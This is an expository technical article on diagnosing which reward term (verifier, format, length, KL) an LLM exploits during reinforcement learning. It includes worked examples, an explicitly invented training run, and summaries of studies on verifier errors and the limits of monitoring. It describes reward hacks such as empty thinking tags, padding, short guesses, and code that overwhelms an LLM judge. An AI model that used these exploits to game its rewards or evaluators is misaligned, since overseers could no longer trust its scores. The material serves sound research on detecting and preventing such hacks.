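# Attributing reward hacking among format, length and verifier terms in LLM reinforcement learning

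## How a reward with several terms trains a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring its output and making high-scoring output more likely. Developers of large language models use it after a model has learned to predict text, so that its answers are more often correct or people like them better. The score, called the reward, is usually a sum of terms for the answer, its format and its length, minus a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. Reward hacking occurs when a model raises this sum without doing the task better. Attributing the hacking means finding out which term the model is exploiting.

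### Policy, prompt, response and reward

The model being trained is called the policy. Given a prompt, such as a maths problem or a user's request, it generates a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, sampling each from a probability distribution that depends on the prompt and the tokens so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in standard reinforcement learning terms: the state is the text so far, the action is the next token, and an episode ends when the policy emits an end-of-sequence token or reaches the maximum length. The reward is typically zero at every step except the last, so a response of several thousand tokens receives a single number that doesn't show which passages contributed to it.

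The part of the reward meant to measure the task itself is the base objective. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) it comes from a verifier, a program or model that decides whether to accept an answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of verifier errors, group verifiers by how they work: some compare the final answer with a reference answer, some run the response (a program against unit tests, or a proof in a proof checker), and some are language models acting as judges. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) has a compact statement of what such training maximises. The verifier assigns a reward R(x, y) of 1 or 0 to response y on prompt x, and the objective is

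$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y}\,[R(x,y)],$$

where θ stands for the policy's parameters and the average runs over prompts and sampled responses. This is the probability of acceptance. Correctness appears nowhere in it.

Many tasks have no such check. Nobody can write a program that recognises a good summary, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers train a learned reward model on human preferences and use its scores instead. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, showed people four continuations of the same text and asked for the best one. They then fitted a scoring function r so that the chosen continuation b would get a high probability under

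$$\frac{e^{r(x,y_b)}}{\sum_i e^{r(x,y_i)}}.$$

The scoring function is a language model with a new last layer. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, the function takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

A learned reward model reflects the habits of the people who labelled its data. Ziegler and colleagues found that their summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labellers rated these summaries very highly, but the researchers suspected this was partly because some labellers used copying as a quick sign of accuracy.

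### From reward to update

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the older of the two common algorithms, trains a second network to predict how much reward a response will earn, and reinforces tokens that lead to more reward than predicted. PPO also clips each update, so that changing the policy beyond a set limit in one step does not improve the training objective further.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek's researchers introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), does without the second network. For each prompt the policy samples a rollout group, a set of G responses, and the reward function scores all of them. The advantage of response i, meaning how much better it scored than its comparison baseline, is then

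$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that practitioners often sample many more responses per prompt than with PPO because the only baseline is the rest of the group. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per prompt.

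If a 0/1 verifier accepts four responses in a group of sixteen, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted response has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58. If the verifier accepts only one, that response has an advantage of about +3.87. Training therefore reinforces a rare success strongly, and it reinforces a wrong answer just as strongly if the verifier accepts it by mistake. Gupta and Joshi make the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts. If all sixteen responses get the same score, every advantage is zero and the group contributes no learning signal.

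When the reward comes only at the end of a response, GRPO gives every token in it the same advantage, so it reinforces a paragraph of filler in an accepted answer as much as the step that solved the problem.

### The general reward

The rewards that developers use in RLVR and RLHF mostly fit one template:

$$R = w_V V + w_F F + w_L L - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$$

Each part is a reward term, and the weights w and β set how much each term counts. A recipe may set some of these weights to zero.

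- V is the base objective: the verifier's verdict in RLVR, the learned reward model's score in RLHF.
- F pays for format. In RLVR that often means putting the reasoning and the final answer between prescribed tags, so that a program can find them; in RLHF it can be any layout the developer wants.
- L depends on length. It can be a bonus, to encourage longer reasoning, or a penalty, to save computation and curb rambling.
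- KL is a penalty for assigning text different probabilities from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. For a single response it is log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives the response and the probability that the reference model gives it. Averaged over the policy's own responses, this is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, hence the name.

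F and L are shaping terms, which developers include to steer training. They don't have to be added to V. ThinkPrune, one of the length-control methods that Yang and colleagues describe, gives zero reward to any response over a token limit, which is equivalent to multiplying V by 0 when the response is over the limit and by 1 otherwise.

The KL term serves a different purpose from the other terms. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual reason for using it in RLHF: a policy that maximises the learned reward alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Ziegler and colleagues listed three purposes. The term keeps the policy's output varied and keeps it near the kind of text on which the reward model's scores are valid. In their style tasks, they also relied on it to keep the text coherent and on topic, because they asked people to judge only style. Staying near familiar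 text matters less in RLVR, since an exact checker remains valid on unfamiliar text, and developers often set β low or drop the term.

The KL penalty also enters the computation differently from the other terms. PPO implementations subtract it from the reward at each token. Standard GRPO puts it in the loss instead, so it never enters the group comparison. The formula above therefore includes every term that influences the policy, but under GRPO only V, F and L make up the reward used to compute the advantage.

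GRPO adds the format, length and verifier terms together before subtracting the group mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation, so the advantage doesn't show which term produced it. A term's influence depends on how much it varies within the group as well as on its weight. A response can have a high advantage because it is correct, has the right tags, or is short, and in all three cases training makes the policy more likely to produce it.

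Shaping is still often useful, because a 0/1 reward at the end of a long response provides little information, and a format rule can make the answer readable to the checker. But Yang and colleagues point out that each added shaping component gives the policy something new to exploit.

### A real reward: DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known published example is short. In DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the developers trained a model called DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and this reward:

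$$\mathrm{Reward} = \mathrm{Reward}_{acc} + \mathrm{Reward}_{format}$$

The accuracy term compared the final answer of a maths problem with a reference, or ran code against predefined test cases. The format term rewarded enclosing the reasoning in thinking tags. In the notation above, the two terms had equal weight (w_V = w_F) and the length term had zero weight (w_L = 0). β was 0.001, against 0.04 in the earlier DeepSeekMath run. Each training step used 32 questions, with 16 responses to each.

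The two terms overlap more than the equation suggests. The accuracy check could only read a maths answer given in a specified form, such as inside a box, so a response with the wrong layout could lose its accuracy reward as well. The format term is also easy to overlook, because the paper's introduction describes the reward signal as based solely on the correctness of final predictions, and the format term appears a few pages later.

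DeepSeek's developers did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them would take more resources and complicate the process. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the training run.

The reward for the full DeepSeek-R1 model had more terms. The developers added a language consistency term to the rule-based reward, measuring the share of words in the target language, because R1-Zero had mixed English and Chinese. For general requests, they also added learned reward models and a format term. They used the preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that stage, because they had found that more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. An appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* gives an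 example in which the reward rises during training with a learned reward model for helpfulness, while performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declines. The developers attribute this to flaws in the reward model, which is plausible given their experience, but the two curves alone would look the same if a different term were at fault.

### False positives, false negatives and exploits

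A verifier produces a false positive when it accepts a wrong answer and a false negative when it rejects a right one. Gupta and Joshi give examples of both. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" when the reference answer is "1/2", and attackers have got language-model judges to approve a response that was just a single colon. False negatives earn no reward, but they can still change the policy's behaviour. In one experiment in their survey, a policy learned to answer in Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English.

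An exploit, or reward hack, is behaviour that earns reward without the quality the reward was meant to measure. This definition covers more than a verifier's false positives. For example, a response with empty thinking tags exploits the format term even if the verifier makes no mistake. The definition also applies to RLHF, where a learned reward model gives scores instead of verdicts and the closest equivalent to a false positive is a response that scores higher than a careful reader would rate it.

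Researchers define reward hacking differently. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* counts a single accepted wrong answer as a hack. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) applies the term only to a whole run, when the policy raises its trained reward while the true objective falls. Researchers also disagree about which false positives matter. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) treats every one as an exploitable shortcut, whereas Gupta and Joshi call an error exploitable only if it depends on some property of the response that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. The narrower usage is better for attribution, because a verifier that errs at random gives the policy nothing to learn, and the behaviour that needs fixing is the kind that recurs because some term keeps rewarding it.

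### Why it matters which term is at fault

Suppose responses have doubled in length and accuracy has fallen. If a length bonus is rewarding the extra words, the developer should cut the bonus. If the verifier is a language-model judge that can mistake long wrong answers for correct ones, the developer needs a better judge. Adding a length penalty in the second case would shorten the responses, but the judge would still accept wrong answers, and the penalty might also cut reasoning that had been helping. Replacing the verifier in the first case would not help either, because the bonus would still reward extra words whether or not the answer is right.

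*Gaia2* (2026), which introduces a benchmark for language-model agents, reports a verifier failure that a reader of the transcripts could reasonably have mistaken for a length or formatting problem. The developers used the benchmark's verifier as a training reward. On search tasks, where a successful run needs only one write action, the agent learned to fill that action with increasingly complex code, which overwhelmed the language-model judge inside the verifier and produced false positives. The developers then added a general style check to the verifier and reported that this prevented further hacking in follow-up experiments. The check resembles a format term, but it is part of V and changes which responses the verifier accepts, whereas a separate style bonus would have left the false positives in place.

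Three symptoms come up often in training logs, and each has more than one possible source.

Padding, where responses get longer with no gain in content, is the most familiar exploit. A length bonus can cause it, and so can a learned reward model that favours long answers. DeepSeek's developers matched the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in their reward-model data to limit that bias. R1-Zero's responses lengthened throughout training with no length term, while its accuracy rose, so growth in length does not prove an exploit.

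The policy may also produce empty reasoning tags, opening and closing the thinking section with almost nothing inside. The format term is an obvious possible cause, because a check for tags alone gives an empty pair full reward. A length penalty can have the same effect by penalising every token between the tags. The verifier can also contribute. Gupta and Joshi report that when they trained against a language-model judge, half of the ten runs on a set of maths problems collapsed, mostly to empty outputs that the judge accepted.

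Terse wrong answers may come from a length penalty with too much weight, but a verifier that accepts some short guesses will also produce them, and so can a format term. If writing out the working adds 0.3 to the length penalty and raises the chance of a 1-point accuracy reward by only 0.2, guessing earns more reward on average. Under a reward like R1-Zero's, a wrong answer in the right tags still earns the format reward, however little work went into it.

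## What it means to blame one term

A developer who blames the length term for reward hacking may mean that the term accounts for most of the rise in reward, that the hacking would stop without it, or that it doesn't measure what it should. Each claim needs its own evidence, because any one of them can be true while the others are false.

- Accounting: which term's score rose, and how much of the rise in total reward came from it. The training logs are enough to settle this.
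- Cause: which term would have to change for the behaviour to stop. This is a question about a training run that nobody has done yet.
- Fault: which term departs from what its designer meant. Settling this takes a statement of what the designer meant and, for some terms, evidence from outside the run.

### An invented run

All figures in this example are invented. A developer trains a model on maths problems with the reward

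$$R = V + 0.2F + 0.3L,$$

where V is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer, F is 1 if the response has the right tags, and L is 1 if it stays under a token limit. The logs contain these averages:

| Term | Weight | Mean at start | Mean at end | Contribution to the rise in R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| F | 0.2 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| L | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| R | | 0.59 | 1.02 | 0.43 |

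The length term contributes the most, and a developer who stopped here would probably blame it. The verifier term seems fine, since acceptance has risen by 15 percentage points.

The developer then audits the training by scoring a sample of responses with a more trusted check that is not part of the reward. A mathematician marks responses from before and after training and finds that true correctness fell from 0.40 to 0.34. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, the 40% of responses it accepted at the start were all correct. The 55% it accepted at the end are made up of 34% of all responses that were correct and 21% that were wrong. V's gain of 0.15 is therefore 0.21 from new false acceptances minus 0.06 from lost correct answers.

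So V is at fault, although it was the second-largest contributor in the accounts. Whether L is also at fault depends on what the developer wanted it to do. If the aim was to save computation, L worked as intended. If the aim was to get the same solutions in fewer words, L is faulty too, because it rewards a short wrong answer as much as a short right one.

The question of cause needs one more assumption. Suppose that at the end of training the 10% of responses over the token limit are still right 40% of the time, with no false acceptances among them. The short responses must make up the rest of the averages, so the verifier accepts about 57% of them and about 33% are right. Every response has the right tags by now, which leaves V and L to decide which way of answering earns more:

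| Reward | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.57 + 0.30 = 0.87 | 0.40 |
| Length term removed | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Verifier repaired | 0.33 + 0.30 = 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Both changes | 0.33 | 0.40 |

Neither change alone gives the more accurate way of answering the higher reward. If the developer repeated the training with only L removed (a drop-one run), the model would still give short answers, and L would seem not to be a cause. If the long responses were right 65% of the time and the short ones stayed as they are, either change alone would be enough (0.57 or 0.63 against 0.65), and each term would look like the whole cause. Shares of causal blame therefore need not add up to 100%, unlike shares in the accounts, which always do.

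F contributed 0.10 to the rise, but it is now saturated, meaning that nearly all responses score the same on it, so under GRPO it no longer influences the policy. The contributions add up to the total rise only because the reward is a sum of the terms. If the developer had multiplied V by L, any split of the rise between them would be a matter of convention.

### When the fault is in one term and the repair in another

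In real training runs, too, the term at fault can differ from the term to repair. Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, studied prompts that combine a request with a constraint that a program can check, such as including exactly five numbers. The verifier checks only the constraint. On one prompt, DeepSeek V4 Pro replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4," and passed. Three language-model judges gave that reply an average of 2.00 out of 10 for how well it answered the request, compared with 9.33 for the same model's reply when the prompt had no constraint.

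Yoon and colleagues then used this kind of verifier as the training reward for five model configurations of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Average constraint satisfaction rose from 26.98 to 44.93 out of 100, while response quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10. Quality fell in all five configurations. This would still happen if the verifier judged every constraint correctly, because V doesn't measure whether the response fulfills the rest of the request. Looking for mistaken verdicts would therefore not reveal the fault.

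The researchers' repair keeps the constraint checks and adds a bonus of 0.1 for a response whose average log-probability, given the request alone, lies between two reference values. The lower value comes from the model's answer, before training, to the request with the constraint, and the upper value comes from its answer, also before training, to the request without it. Above the upper value the whole reward is zero, because the researchers found that rewarding probability without a ceiling led to repeated phrases. With this reward, average quality was 4.59, slightly above its level before training, and constraint satisfaction reached 34.64. The repair therefore prevented the average loss of quality but lost more than half the gain in constraint satisfaction.

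*AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a plainer case, in a model that names the emotions in a video. The accuracy metric ignored synonyms, so listing more emotion words carried no penalty and made a match with the reference answer more likely. The model produced long lists. The fault was in the accuracy metric, although a developer might call this a length problem. The reward had no length term at that point, and the researchers fixed the fault by multiplying the accuracy reward by a length penalty.

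A length term can also suppress an exploit that another term rewards. *How2Everything* (2026) trained models to write step-by-step instructions, with a pass-or-fail quality score as the main reward and smaller terms for format and length. Without the length term, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 67.00 on the paper's benchmark instead of 48.62, and its answers averaged 149 tokens instead of 97. A 4-billion-parameter model changed in the same direction. The paper calls this verbosity hacking and concludes that the length term is necessary. But it marks the runs without the term as preliminary, and the numbers don't rule out that some of the longer instructions were better. If the paper is right, removing L lets the model exploit a flaw in V.

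### Why "shaping" is not a defence

Reinforcement learning has a well-known guarantee for extra rewards, and one might expect it to protect format bonuses and length penalties. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a particular kind of bonus never changes which policy is best. To build one, choose any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state. For each step from state s to state s′, add the bonus

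$$B(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ, the discount factor, sets how much less a reward counts when it comes a step later. They also proved that, apart from positive linear rescaling, no other change to the reward is safe without further assumptions about the environment. They traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. A typical bug, as Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, describes it, is a reward for reaching some area with no matching charge for leaving it, so that the agent earns more by going back again and again.

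For a language model, the state s₀ is the prompt, and sᵢ is the prompt followed by the first i tokens. Over a finished response of N tokens the bonuses sum to

$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\gamma^i\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1})-\Phi(s_i)\big) = \gamma^N\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and cancels. Φ(s₀) depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every response to that prompt, but Φ(s_N) depends on the finished response and can change which response scores highest. Grześ illustrates the danger with two end states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. With the bonus included, the first has the higher return whenever γ is above 10/99. Grześ proposes setting the potential of every final state to zero, so that the bonus sums to −Φ(s₀), a constant for each prompt.

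In GRPO, a bonus that meets the condition would have no effect if it were summed and added at the end of the response. The sum is the same for every response to a given prompt, so subtracting the group mean removes it. Format and length terms work in GRPO only because they score some finished responses higher than others, and any term that does so falls outside the guarantee.

A penalty of c per token shows the difference. With γ = 1, it corresponds to the potential Φ(sᵢ) = −ci and totals −cN over N tokens, so longer responses score lower. To meet the zero-potential condition, the reward at the last token would have to cancel all the earlier penalties. *Length Value Model* (2026) proposes a potential that meets this condition, based on a network that models length token by token, and contrasts it with a direct length penalty, which changes the policy's objective. The proposed potential only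 redistributes credit among the tokens of a response, but that guarantee no longer applies directly if the network changes during training.

A term that can change the best policy won't necessarily do so. In the invented run, F and L together are worth at most 0.5, so any accepted response outscores any rejected one. A model that could always find a right answer under the token limit could maximize all three terms at once. In practice, though, different ways of answering have different chances of being right, and a length term worth 0.3 outweighs any improvement in acceptance of less than 30 percentage points.

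Fault is better judged on the responses that training produced than on whether some policy could exploit a term, because some conceivable policy could exploit almost any term. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call two reward functions hackable if some pair of policies comes out in one order under the first and in the opposite order under the second. Over the set of all stationary policies (those whose choices depend only on the current state), two rewards can avoid this only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is trivial, scoring every policy the same. By that standard nearly every usable reward is faulty, and Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) object in *Correlated Proxies* that the definition is too restrictive for this reason. The result also depends on which policies are considered. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*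 (2026) restates a corrected theorem that, for a finite set of policies under a mild condition, a non-trivial proxy that is neither hackable nor equivalent always exists.

### How accepted errors grow

In the invented run the verifier's errors went from nothing to more than a third of all accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* contains a mathematical account of when this happens. It sorts responses into correct ones, hacks (wrong but accepted) and rejected ones, with probabilities p_G, p_H and p_N, and at first assumes no false negatives. Acceptance is p = p_G + p_H, and the hacked share is q = p_H/p, the fraction of accepted responses that are wrong. Correctness is therefore p(1 − q), and its rate of change over training time is

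$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

As acceptance rises, the first part adds to correctness and the second subtracts from it. Whenever the loss is larger than the gain, reward rises while correctness falls. In the invented run, where q went from 0 to 0.38, the gain is 0.15 and the loss is 0.55 × 0.38, or 0.21.

To find out when q grows, the analysis replaces training with an idealised version, gradient flow, in which the parameters always move in the direction that raises acceptance fastest. Write s_G for the gradient of log p_G, the direction in parameter space that raises the log-probability of correct responses fastest, and s_H and s_N likewise for hacks and rejected responses. As long as all three kinds of response have some probability, the hacked share grows exactly when

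$$(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2 > 0.$$

The second part, which the paper calls hack bias, is never negative. Training reinforces hacks in proportion to their share of accepted responses, so at fixed gradients a larger share strengthens the push towards more hacks. The first part, leakage, is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers. It can be negative, and if it is negative enough, the hacked share shrinks. When hacks are rare at the start, as in the invented run, hack bias is close to zero, so growth has to begin with leakage or a push from another reward term.

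In a small simulated problem in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the change in correctness during training depended on what share of the accepted responses were hacks at the start. When the share was 50%, correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 10%, both correctness and reward improved.

In the language-model test, a Qwen2 model with half a billion parameters had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, and the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final pair and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of test responses, though only 2.2% of the responses were correct. This shows that the effect persists in ordinary, noisy training. It gives little indication of how often such collapses occur elsewhere, because the researchers planted the shortcut in the prompt and had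 first fine-tuned the model on a mixture in which 30% of the examples were hacks.

The algebra extends to rewards with several terms. Under gradient flow, the log-odds of a hack among accepted responses, log(p_H/p_G), change at the rate (s_H − s_G) · u, where u is the direction of the update. If u is the weighted sum of the gradients of V, F and L, the rate splits into one contribution from each term. The split measures each term's effect at one moment in training, not whether the term is faulty. A length term that counts tokens perfectly can still raise the hacked share if shortening responses reduces correct answers more than it reduces hacks. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation makes the split inexact, and computing the split requires knowing which accepted responses are wrong.

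### What the training record cannot reveal

No amount of logging supplies that knowledge. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* considers a generous record, with every prompt, response, verdict, parameter value, probability and gradient, but no information about correctness beyond the verifier's verdicts. It proves three limits on what anyone can guarantee from such a record:

- Detection (Proposition 4.1): no monitor can tell a run with hacks from a run without them. Whatever its detection rate when hacks exist, its false-alarm rate when they don't is the same.
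- Identification (Proposition 4.2): even if the monitor knows that hacks exist, it can't guarantee the right label for any accepted response. For each response there is a possible truth under which it errs at least half the time.
- Control (Proposition 4.3): no automatic correction based on the record can guarantee fewer hacks without also losing correct answers.

The proof of the first compares two worlds with the same verifier, starting model and random numbers. Every accepted answer is right in one world, while some are wrong in the other. Training uses only the verdicts, so both runs sample the same first response, give it the same reward and make the same update. The same holds at every later step. The two records are therefore identical, and a monitor that reads them must raise the same alarm in both worlds.

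The other two proofs use a pair of worlds in which the right and wrong accepted answers are swapped. Any label is right in one world and wrong in the other, and an update that reduces hacks in one reduces correct answers in the other. More data from the same verifier doesn't help, because the verifier produces the same data in both worlds.

The arithmetic depends on the assumption that the verifier has no false negatives. Suppose that in the invented run the verifier had wrongly rejected 4% of responses at the start and 2% at the end. With the same acceptance and the same audited correctness, V's gain would be 0.19 of new false acceptances less 0.04 of lost correct acceptances, instead of 0.21 less 0.06. An auditor who sampled only accepted responses would miss part of the change. The limits on monitoring still hold, because allowing false negatives only adds to the range of situations that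 could be true.

The paper also assumes that the verifier and the mix of prompts stay fixed. Its growth analysis therefore doesn't cover runs where developers add tests or reorder prompts partway through, since acceptance can then jump with no change in the policy. Adding tests can also help with attribution, because new tests that reject previously accepted programs provide evidence about the old tests that the original record lacks.

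The proofs assume that nobody knows anything about correctness beyond what the verifier provides, and this is the premise that most often fails in practice. They treat correctness as an arbitrary label that could attach to any accepted text, but the paper acknowledges that knowledge of the task can rule out the alternatives on which they depend. For example, the record contains the full text of the responses, so a person who understands the digit task could see at a glance that the first digits are wrong. The propositions therefore allow a monitor to succeed, but only by using knowledge that the verifier did not provide. In the digit experiment, using labels for a quarter of accepted responses in a corrected training update brought correctness to 95.2%.

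Format and length terms are much easier to check than the verifier term. Anyone with the saved responses can recount the tokens or run a better tag parser to see whether F and L scored what they were supposed to. The KL term can also be computed from the two models' probabilities. But running the verifier again on the same responses only repeats its verdicts, including the errors. An investigation that uses only the logs is therefore biased towards finding faults in F and L, and a lack of evidence against V is only weak evidence that V is sound until someone has audited the verifier's verdicts.

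The asymmetry applies to what a term scores, not to whether the term serves its purpose. A parser can confirm that the thinking tags are there, but deciding whether the text between them is useful reasoning requires judging its content, just as deciding whether an answer is correct does.

### Errors present at the start and errors that training adds

An audit of the final model alone can still mislead, because it doesn't show whether training made the model better or worse. In the invented run, the verifier accepted 55% of answers at the end but only 34% were correct, a gap of 21 percentage points. Suppose a second run ends with the same figures and also starts with 40% acceptance, but only 25% of its answers are correct at the start. Its gap was already 15 points before training, and correctness then rose by 9 points. Training improved the second model despite a poor verifier, whereas it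 made the first model worse.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) defines the proxy gap g(π) of a policy π as its average score under the training reward minus its average score on the true task. Subtracting the starting policy's gap, g(π) − g(π₀), separates errors that training amplified from errors that were already there. This difference, the amplified gap, is 0.21 in the first run and 0.06 in the second.

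The gap is only meaningful if both scores use the same scale. V can be compared with audited correctness because both are fractions of responses. The total reward R is on a different scale because F and L add points of their own, which put R 0.19 above correctness in the first run before training begins. Wahi also notes that a reward that is too high by a constant has a gap but still ranks every response correctly, so he recommends reporting the two scores separately as well.

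The gap can widen while the task score stays the same. Wahi cites a case from automated prompt revision, where the model's weights don't change. One revised prompt raised a judge's approval rate for the system's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary. The system's precision at identifying defects did not change, so someone who looked only for falling task performance would have missed the exploit.

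The two parts of the gap require audits at different times. An audit before training measures the verifier's errors on the responses the model already gives, and a developer can fix those errors before training starts. The amplified part shows up only if the developer repeats the audit during training, on responses from the current policy, because an exploit too rare to appear in the first sample may have become common.

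## Format bonuses and answer parsing

A verifier that compares a final answer with a reference has to find the answer first. A parser, usually a few lines of code, looks for it in an agreed place, such as a box or a pair of tags, and the verifier checks whatever the parser extracts. The acceptance rate is therefore a product,

$$p = e \times a,$$

where e is the share of responses in which the parser finds an answer, and a is the share of those answers that match the reference. Better formatting can raise the reward through the format term F, and it can also raise V through e.

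Researchers use "format hacking" loosely, for three situations that need different repairs:

- The policy collects the format bonus without the reasoning that the format should enclose. This exploits F.
- The policy learns to put answers where the parser looks, although it could already work them out. V rises, and nothing has gone wrong.
- The parser rejects right answers because they are in the wrong place. These are false negatives of V.

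### Tags with nothing useful inside

Under a reward like R1-Zero's, a correct answer and correct tags earn one point each. Suppose a problem is too hard for the model and all sixteen responses in the rollout group are wrong, but eight have the tags. The verifier term V is zero for the whole group, so the tagged responses have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The update therefore reinforces only the use of tags, whether or not there is reasoning between them.

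Once every response has the tags, F is saturated. It doesn't reward keeping the text between them, but it doesn't usually reward removing it either, although it can if long responses tend to hit the token limit before the closing tag. When the reasoning disappears, it makes sense to check whether another term rewards short reasoning.

In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 extra reward functions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with each in turn. Every run also used three base rewards for tags and answers, which together gave 8 points for a right answer in perfect tags, 3.5 for a wrong answer in perfect tags, and −6.5 for a response with no tags. One of the extra rewards added 5 points for a right answer after at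 most 30 words of thinking. The policy trained with it wrote a nearly empty thinking block followed by an arbitrary number. The parser found an answer in 99.3% of test responses, but only 3.0% of responses were right.

Ahmadi and colleagues blame the brevity bonus for emptying the thinking block. Their baseline supports this, because the same model reached 43.8% when trained on the base rewards alone. The format terms didn't empty the block, but they also did nothing to discourage guessing once every guess came in perfect tags.

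Their highest-scoring extra reward looks even easier to exploit. It gives 3 points if the thinking block has at least three non-empty lines, whatever they contain. The researchers checked the trained policy for padding and found an average of 6.47 lines in correct responses and 5.51 in incorrect ones. Lines with arithmetic made up 63% of the total in correct responses and 51% in incorrect ones. They concluded that the policy was not padding its reasoning with empty lines. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the reward ignores empty lines and adding them could not have raised the score. Correct answers may also come with more working in any model. The overall line count is more reassuring, because the median response had six lines and the reward gives nothing extra for lines beyond the third.

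Researchers disagree about how much a separate format term is needed. In *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*, a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) warn that format rewards may encourage reward hacking, citing two of these attempts, Open-Reasoner-Zero by Hu and colleagues and Logic-RL by Xie and colleagues. They also report Hu and colleagues' finding that a model trained on accuracy alone, with a well-designed prompt, quickly learns the desired format. Ahmadi and colleagues, however, cite Logic-RL as evidence that strict formatting rules can stabilise training on small datasets. These claims can both be true, since a rule that stabilises training can still reward tags with nothing useful inside.

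Hu and colleagues' result makes sense if the parser is strict, because V then already rewards the format whenever the answer is right. F then mainly adds a reward for well-formatted wrong answers. That reward helps early in training, when right answers are rare, but a policy can also earn it without solving anything.

### Penalising missing reasoning

Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, tried penalties instead. Earlier work on medical multiple-choice questions had found two habits in models trained on answer correctness. Sometimes the thinking tags held a single sentence naming the treatment, with no reasoning. At other times the model reasoned step by step, but outside the tags. Their reward for a response was

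$$R = R_{binary} - 0.5\,P_{answer} - 0.3\,P_{structural}.$$

R_binary is 1 for a right answer in the correct format, 0 for a wrong answer in the correct format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published definition leaves out the fourth case, a right answer in the wrong format.

P_answer is a penalty meant to discourage answers given without reasoning. It applies when the thinking text is close enough in meaning to stock phrases such as "the correct answer is", as measured by sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings). P_structural is a fixed penalty for writing too many words before the opening thinking tag.

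The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 medical exam questions. They tested them on 200 further questions from the same dataset and 200 health questions from a different benchmark. The violation rate is the share of responses that trigger either detector:

| Model | Test questions | Original model | Fine-tuned, no penalties | Fine-tuned, with penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
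| Qwen2.5-3B | same dataset | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | other benchmark | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | same dataset | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | other benchmark | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

The penalties clearly changed the Qwen model's behaviour. Its accuracy on the exam questions rose from 0.34 to 0.40 with the penalties, so the cleaner format did not visibly reduce its accuracy. For Llama, the differences between the last two columns are ten responses or fewer out of 200, and one of them is a change for the worse.

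Whether the penalties produced more reasoning is less clear. In a separate comparison at several detector thresholds, the violation rate was 0.13 without the penalties and 0.02 with them. Answers without reasoning accounted for at most 0.01 in either case, so nearly all the improvement came from less text before the thinking tag. That text was often misplaced reasoning, and removing it makes a response tidier but doesn't fix one that had no reasoning.

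The violation rate also relies on the same detectors as the penalties, so a policy that learned to give away the answer in words the detectors miss would look like an improvement. Two language-model judges, GPT-4o and MedGemma, checked the Llama model more independently, but they barely agreed with each other. With the penalties in place, the correlation between their scores was 0.02 for format and 0.00 for reward hacking.

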